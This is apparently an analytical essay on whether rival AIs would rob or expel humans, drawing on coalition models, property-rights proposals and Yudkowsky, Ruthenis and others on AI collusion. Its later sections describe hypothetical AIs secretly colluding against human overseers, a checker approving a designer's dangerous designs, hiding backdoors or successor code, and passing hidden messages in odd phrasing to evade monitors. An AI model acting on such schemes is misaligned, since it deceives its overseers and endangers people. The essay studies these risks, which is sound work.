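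If there are only two AIs, with powers of 5 and 4, and the humans have a power of 2, nobody is expelled. The two AIs could expel the humans together, but the AI with 4 would then be alone with a stronger rival, so it needs the humans as a counterweight and will not help remove them. If the humans had only 0.5, they could not serve as a counterweight, because the AI with 5 would be stronger than the other two parties combined and would take everything.

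| Power of the AIs | Power of humans | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 | The three AIs |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 |
| 4, 5 | 2 | Everyone |
| 4, 5 | 0.5 | The AI with 5 |

In these examples, humans survive only when the AIs that remain with them would not be a stable group on their own. The fear of being next protects humans only in that situation. Hanson's argument is right about the pair with 4 and 5, because the weaker AI can see that it would be the next target after the humans, but it fails for the three AIs facing humans with 0.1, because none of them would be targeted next.

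More power can make humans less safe. Among the three AIs with power 3, 4 and 5, humans survive if their own power is between 1 and 5. Below 1, they are too weak to be a useful partner. Just above 5, they become the strongest party, and the three AIs combine to expel them. To be safe again, humans would need more than 12, the AIs' combined power.

### Whether parity helps

In this model, parity among the AIs can help humans by making a little human power decisive. If the three AIs had powers of 4.9, 5 and 5.1, humans would need just over 0.1 to become a useful third partner for the two weaker AIs. Humans with 0.2 would survive, and the AI with 5.1 would be eliminated.

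But parity does not ensure their safety. Suppose power matches property in the earlier example of five AIs with 19 per cent each and humans with 5. Any three of the AIs have 57 per cent of the power and would hold together afterwards. The other two AIs and the humans have only 43 per cent, so the model predicts that the three will expel them. (Exact ties would complicate this, so Egorov and Sonin assume that tiny random differences in power always break them.) Each AI has good reason to be afraid, but this doesn't help the humans, because even the two AIs about to lose everything could not save themselves by siding with the humans.

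Egorov and Sonin point out that parties of equal power form a stable group only if their number is one less than a power of two, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15. Three or seven equal AIs could therefore be stable by themselves, but five could not. It would be unwise to treat these exact numbers as a forecast for real AIs, but the result shows that adding another equal rival can make a safe arrangement unsafe, or the reverse. Adding rivals therefore does not reliably protect anyone.

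Egorov and Sonin illustrate the model with the struggle to succeed Stalin. They give the five leading figures powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The group is stable while Stalin, with 20, is alive. After he dies, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services, has 10, while Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin have 12 between them. The three combine to remove Beria, as they did in 1953. Stalin's greater power had protected Beria, the second strongest member, who became the next target as soon as Stalin died.

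The example is less convincing as a test, because the power values were chosen to fit a known outcome. It also shows how such a coalition can fail later. In the model, the three survivors form a stable coalition, but by 1958 Khrushchev had pushed the other two out of the leadership. Their relative power had changed, which can happen in the model only when someone is expelled.

Broader evidence suggests that members of a ruling group have reason to fear one another. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. They also cite research on African governments, which found that ruling coalitions were larger than they needed to be to win and represented ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. However, humans with almost no power would have a weaker claim to a place in a ruling coalition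 than a large ethnic group, which may be able to rebel if it loses its place in government.

### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include precedent in Hanson's sense. One expulsion doesn't make another easier to organise, and nobody learns from it. Whether an AI is next depends only on who remains and how strong they are. If a first attack did make later ones easier, AIs might be afraid even in a coalition that the model treats as stable. The model also leaves out the distinction between humans and AIs, since its parties differ only in power. Adding that distinction could remove some of the fear that protects humans in the model, for example if the AIs with power 4 and 5 both believed that no AI would ever attack another.

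The model leaves out the damage and risks of fighting, which makes it too pessimistic about humans who have very little power. When the three AIs expel humans with a power of 0.1, the strongest AI's share rises from 41.3 to 41.7 per cent. A modest amount of damage, or a small chance that the attack would fail, would cancel this gain. The model also ignores trade. Expelling a party that makes something useful would reduce the total left to share.

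Another assumption, that each party's share of the wealth equals its share of the power, is too optimistic because it makes weak humans poor and hardly worth robbing. Real humans could be both weak and rich. The three AIs would then gain far more than 0.4 percentage points by expelling them, and would accept much more damage to do so.

Humans also appear as a single party that can add its power to either side. Eight billion people under some 200 governments would find it difficult to act as one. An AI might win over some governments and fight others, or persuade many people that its rivals were the real danger. The humans' power of 2 helps the AIs with 3 and 4 only if those AIs can count on humans to use it on their behalf, at the right time and as quickly as AIs fight.

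In the model, the parties know one another's power exactly, which real parties would not. When the humans have a power of 2 and the AIs have 4 and 5, the weaker AI defends the humans because it is sure that it would lose to its rival without them. If it wrongly believed that it was the stronger AI, it would be glad to see the humans eliminated. Uncertainty could also help humans, since an AI unsure of its rank might prefer to keep every possible ally.

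Perhaps the model's most important omission is that nobody can make a binding promise. The AIs with 4 and 5 spare the humans because the weaker one cannot trust the stronger to leave it alone afterwards. If the stronger AI could prove it would keep its word, for example by letting its rival examine its code, the two could safely expel the humans and divide their property.

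## Property rights shared by AIs and humans

In the coalition model, AIs that expel humans damage nothing they will need afterwards. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes that AIs hold property under the same law as humans, so that robbing humans would instead endanger a system that the AIs' own wealth depended on. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

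### What AIs would lose by robbing humans

The proposal applies to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, which Assadi thinks was not yet true of the models of early 2026. Such an AI could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own things like land and shares. Humans could no longer own the AI, but they could own almost anything else, including the companies that build AIs.

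Assadi's argument rests partly on Hanson's point about the fear of being the next to lose one's property. Assadi adds that people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing, so even an AI whose own property was safe would find less to buy. The example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because the economy would collapse if nobody trusted property rights.

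This doesn't depend on human labour. Even if all humans lived on income from what they own, taking their shares might still alarm every other shareholder. AIs wouldn't need human feelings about property either. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers usually made good hunters share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. On this view, secure property solves a coordination problem and doesn't come from a human instinct.

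Assadi's main evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. However, Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking from people whose work the country needed. Peasants plant less when they expect to lose the harvest, but taking a retired shareholder's shares doesn't reduce output in this way, because she has already stopped working.

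Japan after the Second World War is a closer comparison. The government made landlords sell most of the land they rented out, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. Fear of losing the land in turn did not stop its new owners from farming it, and the economy grew quickly for decades. A government can therefore take most of a rentier class's property without frightening everyone else, at least if they understand why it chose that class.

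### Three other places to draw the line

A shared system will last only if AIs cannot easily settle on a different one. Assadi considers three rival focal points: property rights for a single superintelligent AI, for the AIs that are best at coordinating, or for AIs in general.

A single AI could ignore everyone else's property if it outgrew the world economy before any rival caught up. This might happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. Assadi puts the chance at 5 to 10 per cent, starting from a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and otherwise slows down. Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but past progress also relied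 on more chips and data. During an explosion, AIs would not have time to build many more chips and would have to produce all their own data. Assadi calls the estimates of *r* extremely noisy, so the 5 to 10 per cent figure is mostly a judgement.

The AIs that coordinate best might leave out anyone too slow or simple to take part in their agreements. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate well enough to do without property rights, or that a gap in sophistication leads to robbery. Amazon uses corporate structures that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. People take what they like from ants, but ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example Assadi borrows from the researcher Katja Grace. The ice cream seller is weak evidence, though, because a government stronger than Amazon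 protects him, and independent AIs might have no such government above them.

The line between AIs and humans is the clearest of the three. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that future conflicts might be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs. Assadi thinks AIs would unite against humans if they were denied rights. Slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. But AIs could adopt a rule that protected only AIs without going to war, just by no longer enforcing human claims. Giving AIs rights would remove a grievance but wouldn't remove the line between AIs and humans.

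### AIs that expect to become obsolete

In the interview, Assadi imagined three tiers of AI, all more capable than humans, in a world where humans no longer work. If the stronger AIs robbed the humans, the weakest AIs would fear that they were next. Filan objected that the weakest AIs would still be doing something useful, so the AIs could single out humans as a separate, unproductive class. Assadi replied that the weakest AIs would one day be useless too, while still owning their savings. A rule that let others rob the unproductive would then apply to them.

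This makes Hanson's comparison with retirees more apt, because an AI may well become unproductive. The prospect also gives the AI a reason to think the danger is large. In the earlier example where humans owned 5 per cent of all property, an added risk of just over 5 per cent was enough to make joining the robbery a bad bargain. An AI that was sure to become obsolete would pass that threshold if it saw even a one-in-ten chance that its successors would treat it as it had treated humans. (As before, it would also have to care about the distant future, and its refusal would have to make a difference.)

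Filan also suggested that AIs might be upgraded instead of retiring, since engineers can design an AI, unlike a human brain, to be easy to improve. Assadi asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Assadi also replied that even if engineering reached its limits, tastes might keep changing, so the AIs best at making one year's toy bracelets might not be the best at making the next year's. Both replies are speculative, and the first would help humans only if they could pay for upgrades that kept pace with the AIs'.

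Assadi thinks that even AIs confident of remaining the strongest forever would have to worry about something like a general strike. Filan supposed that the strongest AIs did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did the other 40. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might demand higher wages to make up for the risk to their own savings. Say the weaker AIs earn 40 units a year, all paid by the strongest, and humans receive 3 units a year from their property. If the robbery raised wages by 10 per cent, the strongest AIs would pay 4 more units a year to gain 3. But if humans received 30 units, the strongest AIs would gain 26 units a year after paying the higher wages. Like the fear of being robbed next, the threat of a strike protects humans mainly when they own little.

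The strongest AIs might also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. The economy might also continue to need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the conquerors would have to build replacements. But the replacements would start with no savings, and the conquerors could keep what they had taken.

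The prospect of becoming obsolete deters AIs from robbing humans only while they expect progress to continue. Suppose everyone knows that a certain generation of AIs will be the last. It has no successors to fear, so it can rob the earlier generations. The generation before it will lose everything however well it behaves, so it has no reason to spare its predecessors. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including the first AIs, which then have no reason to spare humans. The rule can hold only if each generation thinks it likely enough that a stronger one will follow. Filan finds it plausible that this condition will hold for a long time after humans become obsolete, although progress might eventually reach a physical limit.

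People are in a similar position, because they may soon be weaker than AIs, yet they kill pigs for food. Assadi thinks this is because most people have never considered that AIs might follow their example, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either, though they have considered it. They may reasonably doubt that their diet will influence any AI, but an AI might have the same doubt about its successors.

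### What conquerors took

Assadi argues that even much stronger conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. After the Mongols conquered China, their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the population instead of killing it and turning the country into pasture. The essay *on owning galaxies*, however, doubts that human property would survive the arrival of superintelligence. It cites the Aztecs, who lost their gold to the Spanish because they were rich but militarily weak.

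In the interview, Assadi said the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because their subjects already accepted them as rulers, which made the country easier to run. The Mongols spared the Chinese in order to tax them. Both groups had something to offer their conquerors, so neither case shows that conquerors would respect the property of rentiers with nothing else to offer.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokees took up farming and adopted a government similar to the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Settlers took their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's policy forced them to move west. Assadi calls this a serious mistake, because it gave tribes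 further west good reason to distrust American offers, which made the later wars worse.

If that is right, betraying one weak group did damage a strong power's reputation. But those who learned from it were other potential victims, and their distrust did not stop the United States from taking their land too. The Cherokees had also gone a long way towards joining the American economic and legal system, and Assadi expects this kind of integration to protect humans.

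Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and the Tasmanians gradually lost many of their technologies. When Europeans arrived, there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of the Tasmanians in scattered fighting and sent survivors to a penal colony. Assadi stresses that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan expects the gap between humans and AIs to become that large eventually. Human safety would then depend on the shared property system and on AIs having developed gradually within it.

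Humans could also lose much of their property without losing all of it. Jefferson's plan was a partly forced sale, and Assadi agreed that it was economically rational, but not that it was just. Filan worried that a small seizure could start a chain reaction, and supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting one. If 100 AIs decided independently, there would be about a 39 per cent chance that at least one tried. A larger number of AIs therefore makes a first seizure more likely, unless the others stop it. Assadi thinks they might, to protect the system, but still expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property. Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

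### Protection through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. Their argument relies on what humans and AIs could gain from trading with each other. In their model, each side gets 3,000 units if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

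Now courts begin to enforce small contracts, and each trade earns each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained from a surprise attack. Mutual attack is still stable, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. But each side now has a reason to keep the peace if it expects the other to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth only δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would prefer to attack, however long the trading could last. The payoffs are invented, but any prize large enough compared with the daily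 gains would have the same effect.

The scheme also works only if human labor remains valuable, which it could even if AIs were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans don't need chips to live. But if it was short of energy, which humans do need, it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. Trade in land and materials would help only until the AIs had bought what they wanted.

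The peace could also end if an AI became strong enough to ignore what it would lose by going to war. In an earlier draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein argue that the AI would have to be extremely powerful. It would need weapons that were cheap, left resources intact and worked too fast for humans to destroy anything in revenge.

Assadi's version could outlast the value of human work, but it needs several AIs that worry about one another. Salib and Goldstein's version doesn't depend on what other AIs think, so it could restrain even a single AI, as long as that AI wasn't too strong.

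Assadi also claims that giving AIs property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because a company could recover the cost of training a free AI only if the AI wanted to share its wages. Filan replied that a company able to instil that wish could probably make the AI do whatever else it liked, which would make property rights less necessary. Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align but thinks that the values of later ones may drift, and property rights are meant to protect humans if that happens.

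### Reputation and law

If AIs and humans traded often enough, they might not need courts, since anyone who cheated would lose future business. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Filan asked Salib why reputation wouldn't be enough. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but argued that it builds on law. Someone who pays an unfamiliar online seller $6,000 for a home battery checks the seller's ratings, but also knows she can sue if the battery never arrives. Communities that manage without courts, like those the law professor Robert Ellickson describes in *Order Without Law*, tend to be small and close-knit, where the same people make small deals over and over. A complex economy is much harder to build that way, because strangers need to rely on one another's promises.

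Whether this helps humans depends on the number of AIs. Three AIs that held most of the power and dealt with one another every day would be a close-knit community. They could perhaps rely on reputation alone, and would not need a legal system that included humans. Millions of AIs, many of them strangers, would have more use for courts. They might keep the existing courts, along with the human claims those courts recognised, to avoid having to build new ones.

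Even when a robbery spreads distrust, people may not distrust the robber. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants, because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The seizures therefore hurt trade well beyond the victims, as Assadi would predict. But other potential victims lost business, while the Inquisition used the seized assets to find more people to rob. AIs that saw a peer rob humans might likewise stop lending to humans and keep dealing with the peer.

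### The city owned by mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They claim that this arrangement could not last, because the law gives control to creatures that cannot enforce it, but they don't claim to know when it would collapse or what would replace it. The example challenges any plan that relies on legal titles.

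Assadi can answer part of this. Humans, unlike mice, understand offers and contracts. Assadi also expects AIs to earn more than humans and invest the money until they own most property, so humans would not stay in charge. If mice owned only 2 per cent of a city's property and governed nothing, its residents would have much less reason to revolt. But humans would start out owning almost everything, like the mice in the original story, and the shared system would have to survive until the human share had shrunk.

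Suppose the residents also rent their homes from the mice, and their pension funds own bonds backed by the mice's buildings. Cancelling every contract with the mice would ruin many residents. But the residents could instead transfer the mice's property to new owners and keep all the leases and bonds in force, so that only the mice would lose. Similarly, AIs that shared a property system with humans would lose a lot by cancelling every contract with them, but might lose very little by transferring humans' shares to new owners.

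The argument from fear of obsolescence has a similar gap. Residents who expect to grow frail will want a rule that protects the frail, but they can write one that covers only residents and not the mice. Likewise, AIs could guarantee the savings of obsolete AIs but not those of humans. Assadi's argument works only if AIs would doubt this guarantee after breaking the older one that covered humans. Residents who had robbed the mice would probably have no such doubt about their own rule. AIs might have more, especially if it were unclear whether the new guarantee covered uploads and companies run jointly by humans and AIs.

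*on owning galaxies* argues that a superintelligence could formally respect property rights and still get people to sign their property away. In the city of mice, a resident could legally get a mouse to sell its property by putting cheese on the square marked "sell". Humans are harder to fool than mice, but they would still need a law against such bargains and AIs willing to enforce it against one another.

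## Why rival AIs might agree to leave humans out

AIs that robbed humans could promise never to rob one another. How the others had treated humans would matter to each AI mainly if it had no better way to judge whether they would keep that promise. Several writers expect that AIs would have much better ways to judge this.

The best-known version of this view comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will kill everyone. In item 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the twenty would obviously cooperate with one another and not with humans, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot take part in agreements that depend on reading it.

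Item 35 gives an example. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs for hidden dangers. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The two could cooperate while the people in charge saw only a design and an approval. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. This could work even if the designer didn't know what the checker wanted, as long as the checker could verify the commitment. Or the designer could hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them.

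Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how hard it would be for the first AIs able to threaten humanity to reach agreements that leave humans out. The difficulty depends on how the AIs would come to trust one another.

### Inspecting a rival's mind

In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may not have to guess whether another AI will steal from them, because they could look inside its mind and check. If AIs could examine one another's code or internal workings, they might not need to rely on reputation.

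Suppose two AIs both run a very simple program that follows the rule "keep agreements with anyone whose code is identical to mine, and take what I can from everyone else". They exchange code, find that it matches, and keep their agreement. An AI that meant to cheat would need different code, and the other AI would notice the difference before the deal began. This works even if the two AIs have never dealt with each other before and don't expect to again. A human has no code to show, so the rule treats humans as outsiders without mentioning them.

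Real AIs with different goals would have different code, but they might compare only the parts that decide whether to keep a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if those parts were hard to read, the AIs could redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy. They admit this may seem like a lot of hassle but think the ability to guarantee a deal could be enormously valuable. An AI might even turn itself into one that betrays humans but never another AI, and prove it. Other AIs would then learn nothing more about their own safety from how it treated humans.

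Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. In *The case for AI property rights*, he describes neural networks as opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than like software that can be formally verified. AIs might gain something by sharing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. But Assadi is not sure this would give them an advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned.

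The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky's list. Christiano expects the first AIs to cooperate with one another to be messy systems that could understand each other's code only by watching behaviour and using the same kinds of tools as humans. In his view, Yudkowsky has identified something that may matter in the long run but has assumed without argument that it will matter early.

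If Assadi and Christiano are right, AIs will at first have to judge one another by conduct, as the argument from reputation requires. But they might not need to consider conduct towards humans. An AI with a copy of a rival's weights could run the copy through thousands of simulated deals with other AIs. If the copy kept its word in all 3,000 of 3,000 independent trials, the observer could be about 95 per cent confident that it would cheat in fewer than one such deal in a thousand. That would be far more direct evidence than anything the rival did to humans. The evidence would be weak, though, if the copy could tell a simulation from a real deal, or if the rival had handed over a different system from the one it was running.

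Inspection could also be quite unreliable and still put humans in danger. In the earlier calculation with equal AIs, an AI whose refusal would stop the seizure should join only if the added risk of losing everything is smaller than the human share of property. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its partner would rob it after they had robbed the humans. It then runs an inspection that catches 80 per cent of treacherous AIs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of trustworthy ones. If the partner passes, the chance of treachery falls to

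(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

If humans own half of everything, the AI should join even without an inspection. If they own 20 per cent, it should join only if its partner passes one. If they own 5 per cent, it should refuse even if its partner passes. But if the partner also passed a second, equally accurate inspection whose errors were unrelated to the first's, the risk would fall to about 2 per cent and the AI should join. Humans' share will be largest at the beginning, so even the crude methods that Christiano expects early AIs to use might be good enough.

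### Building a common successor

Twenty AIs would need 380 inspections to inspect one another, since each would have nineteen rivals to examine. If they built a single new AI to act for all of them, twenty inspections would be enough.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs in this position to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it is harder to ensure that the people running the larger company serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because AIs could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

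Thane Ruthenis describes the same plan in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. The AIs work out how to specify their own goals exactly, build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs, and give it all their resources. They might have to wait until humans were out of the way to do this, but each would know in advance that the gains could be divided fairly, which would make it easier to agree to get rid of the humans.

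A weighted sum might divide the gains less fairly than it seems to. Suppose a tonne of steel makes 100 boxes of paperclips or 80 boxes of staples, and the successor values a box of each equally. It would make only paperclips, and the AI that wanted staples would get nothing. The AIs could solve this by telling the successor to spend half of the steel on each product, but they would have to agree on that split.

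Humans would have trouble joining such a project. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be unable to design a trustworthy mind or tell whether a proposal would cheat them. Ruthenis adds that people who could check whether a new AI shared their values would not need to play rival AIs off against one another, because they could build one that did. Any of the AIs could teach humans how to check, but it would gain nothing by adding another party that wanted a share.

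A merger would also undermine the hope that AIs will need law. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai recalls that Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree wants a country whose inhabitants already respect property for their own reasons. AIs that had combined their goals in a single agent would have no disputes with one another for a court to settle, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain the law that protected humans.

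Assadi discusses a more limited joint project, an AI that the parties build together to enforce a treaty. One party could hide a flaw or a back door in it, and less sophisticated parties might be unable to help design it or inspect it properly. Ruthenis acknowledges in a footnote that AIs might try to sabotage a joint successor, but expects them to handle the problem, as countries sometimes manage to agree on treaties. Cryptography might also let them approve the successor only if it had the agreed goals.

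Assadi's point about less sophisticated parties might also apply to some of the AIs. If the weakest of five AIs could not check the successor's design, it would be in much the same position as the humans, and would have reason to stay out of the merger and perhaps to side with them. That would help humans only if the other four AIs needed the fifth. A merger also requires the AIs to have solved alignment for themselves, since otherwise they could not be sure the successor would pursue their goals. Early AIs might be able to overpower humans before they solved alignment, and would then have to rely on one another's promises for a while.

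### Cooperation without communication

Humans might try to stop AIs from negotiating at all. In the arrangement that Ruthenis criticises, people supervise several AIs, keep them from communicating freely, and reward each one for exposing the others. This puts the AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where exposing another AI is the betrayal. For example, two AIs might get 3 units each if they secretly work together against the humans, and 1 each if they expose each other. If only one exposes the other, it gets 5 and the exposed AI gets nothing.

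Now suppose an AI is playing against an exact copy of itself in an identical situation. The copy will make the same choice, so each will get 3 units if they cooperate or 1 unit if they defect. Some decision theorists conclude that the AI should cooperate. Others object that its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so it should still defect, which is better for it whatever the copy does.

Ruthenis extends the first view to AIs that are not copies. For any given goal and situation there is a best action, so AIs should use increasingly similar methods to find it as they get better at reasoning. Each AI could then predict its rivals by examining its own reasoning. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one. A third criminal whom they don't know well would tell a different story and look like the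 liar. Humans would be in the third criminal's position, even if the AIs bore them no ill will.

The reasoning doesn't require perfect similarity. Let *p* be the chance that the other AI makes the same choice, and suppose that the AI accepts the first view. Cooperating then brings it 3*p* units on average, and exposing the other brings *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so it should cooperate if

3*p* > 5 − 4*p*,

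which means if *p* is above about 0.71.

It is unclear whether independent AIs would reach this level. Two equally good chess players reason similarly but play differently depending on whether they are winning or losing. A strong AI and a weak one could likewise reason in the same way and reach different conclusions. They would also have to predict how they would divide the gains, and the weaker AI might find an equal split natural while the stronger found a split by strength just as natural. Assadi accepts that AIs might cooperate in this way, which decision theorists call acausal cooperation, but says its significance is quite unclear.

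The AIs might also find a way to communicate. Ruthenis suggests they could hide messages in slightly odd phrasing or programming style that only another superintelligence would notice. Humans could reward an AI for reporting hidden messages, but the first message it read might contain a good argument for joining the conspiracy.

One of Ruthenis's readers replied that well-designed software would give AIs little opportunity to conspire. An AI might assess the next five minutes of a hospital patient's treatment, lose all memory of the case, and then assess the strength of a building. It would not know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching. Christiano argues that safeguards need not rely on what AIs already have an incentive to do, because developers can keep training a system until it raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals. He acknowledges that he may be misreading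 Yudkowsky's argument. These replies are promising for AIs that humans still train and run, but they don't help with AIs that own property and make long-term deals, because those AIs would need memories and humans would no longer be training them.

### The tribe between two colonisers

Ruthenis finds inspection and acausal cooperation plausible but thinks rival AIs could agree to leave humans out without either. Oligarchs who hate one another still exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers have cooperated to enslave native peoples. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful communicate with one another more often and in more detail than they do with the weak, or than the weak do among themselves. Each meeting gives those present another chance to improve their terms.

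The post illustrates this with a story about a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations are old enemies and have nothing against the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in exchange for protection. One nation likes the offer and goes home to consider it. Before it meets the tribe again, it meets its enemy many times to discuss borders and other business. It hints in these talks that the tribe dislikes the enemy, which wins it a minor point but makes the enemy suspicious. The tribe's help is now worth less because a trap is less likely to work. When the enemy learns of the scheme, it makes the first nation a better offer, and nobody from the tribe is there to respond. The two nations then join forces against the tribe.

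Infrequent contact can still lead to a good deal. A collector who sells stamps at one auction a year can get a good price if the bidders compete. If the same bidders have lunch together every week, they can agree not to bid against each other, and the collector may never find out why prices fell. Likewise, the tribe loses because its two customers can easily collude. Humans would have even more trouble following what AIs said to one another. For an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, an hour's meeting with humans would seem to last more than a year, during which it could negotiate with every other AI. Humans could send an AI to negotiate for them, but only if they had one they could trust.

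A reader objected that the story gets colonial history wrong, because colonisers mostly raced and fought one another while tribes chose sides. The reader thought the choice of allies probably helped explain why the Cherokees fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off as a result, and the reader agreed that they generally had not. The Scramble for Africa is closer to Ruthenis's story. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, points out that European states divided the continent by negotiating among themselves. Rivalry among colonisers therefore seems to have affected how badly and how soon particular peoples suffered, but it seldom let them keep their land.

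The same reader raised a more serious objection, that some of the AIs might partly share human values. These AIs would have a natural reason to unite around the common cause of humanity, and the others might form an alliance of convenience against them. The reader compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded that the post had not addressed the strongest argument of this kind.

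### What an agreement against humans needs

To exclude humans, the AIs need to reach an agreement easily, divide the gains in a way that lasts, and have no member that would do better by defending humans. Similar reasoning and frequent contact would mainly make the agreement easier to reach, while a joint successor would mainly help it last.

Assadi argues that even rational parties can fail to agree because each has private information. Suppose two AIs could fight over all the property in the world, and the fight would destroy a tenth of it. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects to end up with 54 per cent of the original total and will refuse any smaller share, so no split can satisfy both. If both knew that the odds were even, each would expect only 45 per cent from a fight, and they could agree on half each. But an AI that proved how strong it was might also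 reveal its weaknesses, so it might prefer to leave its rival uncertain.

Mutual inspection would help rival AIs agree on a division if it could show how strong each one is without revealing how to defeat it. Otherwise, they might never agree. Humans would not necessarily be safe even then, because each AI might seize whatever human property it could reach before the other did.

Assadi's other obstacle is commitment, since a party often cannot bind its future self. Suppose two equal AIs agree to split human property equally, but one expects to become three times as strong as the other within a year. That AI could then demand three-quarters of everything, and its partner, foreseeing this, may prefer to leave the humans alone. Mutual inspection would make the most difference here. The partner could safely go ahead if it could see that the other AI would keep to an equal split even after growing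 stronger, and would be unable to rewrite itself in the meantime.

Inspection cannot cover AIs that don't exist yet, which matters to an AI that expects to become obsolete. Such an AI could ask today's AIs to prove that they would build only successors that honoured the agreement. But the proof would have to hold for every later generation, including some much more capable than today's AIs.

Inspection would do less to ensure that no AI defends humans. It would remove some selfish motives for defending them, such as a weaker AI's need for humans as a counterweight or the fear that a peer who robs humans will rob AIs too. It would not remove motives based on trade with humans or care for them. An AI that cared about humans could even use inspection to prove that it would fight for them.

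An AI might deter the others from attacking humans by proving that it will defend them. Suppose twenty equal AIs own 95 per cent of all property, humans own the other 5 per cent, and one of the AIs gives such a proof. The other nineteen hold 90.25 per cent. If beating the defender would destroy a tenth of all property, they would finish with only 90 per cent of the original total even after taking everything left, so they should not attack. But if humans owned half of everything, the nineteen would start with 47.5 per cent and still finish with 90, so they would gain by attacking.

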